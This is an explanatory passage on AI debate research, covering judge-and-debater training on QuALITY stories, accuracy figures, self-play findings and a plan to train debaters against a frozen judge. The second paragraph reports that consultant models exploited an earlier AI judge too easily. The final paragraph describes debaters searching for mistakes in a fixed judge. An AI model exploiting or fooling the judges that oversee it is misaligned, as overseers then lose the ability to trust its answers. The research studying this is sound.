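In 2023, Anthropic trained a judge and debaters together on QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at 67 percent, so the first judge had learned something about judging arguments and not just about the questions. Like the 2018 experiment, this one had no consultancy control.

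*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a later paper on the same benchmark, found that judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates, but not as consultants learned to persuade. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, consultants exploited an earlier AI judge too easily. Training then made the judge better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right, and debate kept its advantage.

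This is the opposite of the result with images, and differences between the tasks could explain why. The debaters on QuALITY had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas the image consultant names whatever class it can best support. Debaters on a story can also make general claims that a single quotation would refute, but debaters limited to four cells of a picture can't.

Training a judge requires questions with known answers. Anthropic planned to train the judge on many tasks with such questions, freeze it, and then train debaters against it on a new task. The debaters would then be looking for mistakes in a fixed judge, as in the experiments where an opponent helped most.
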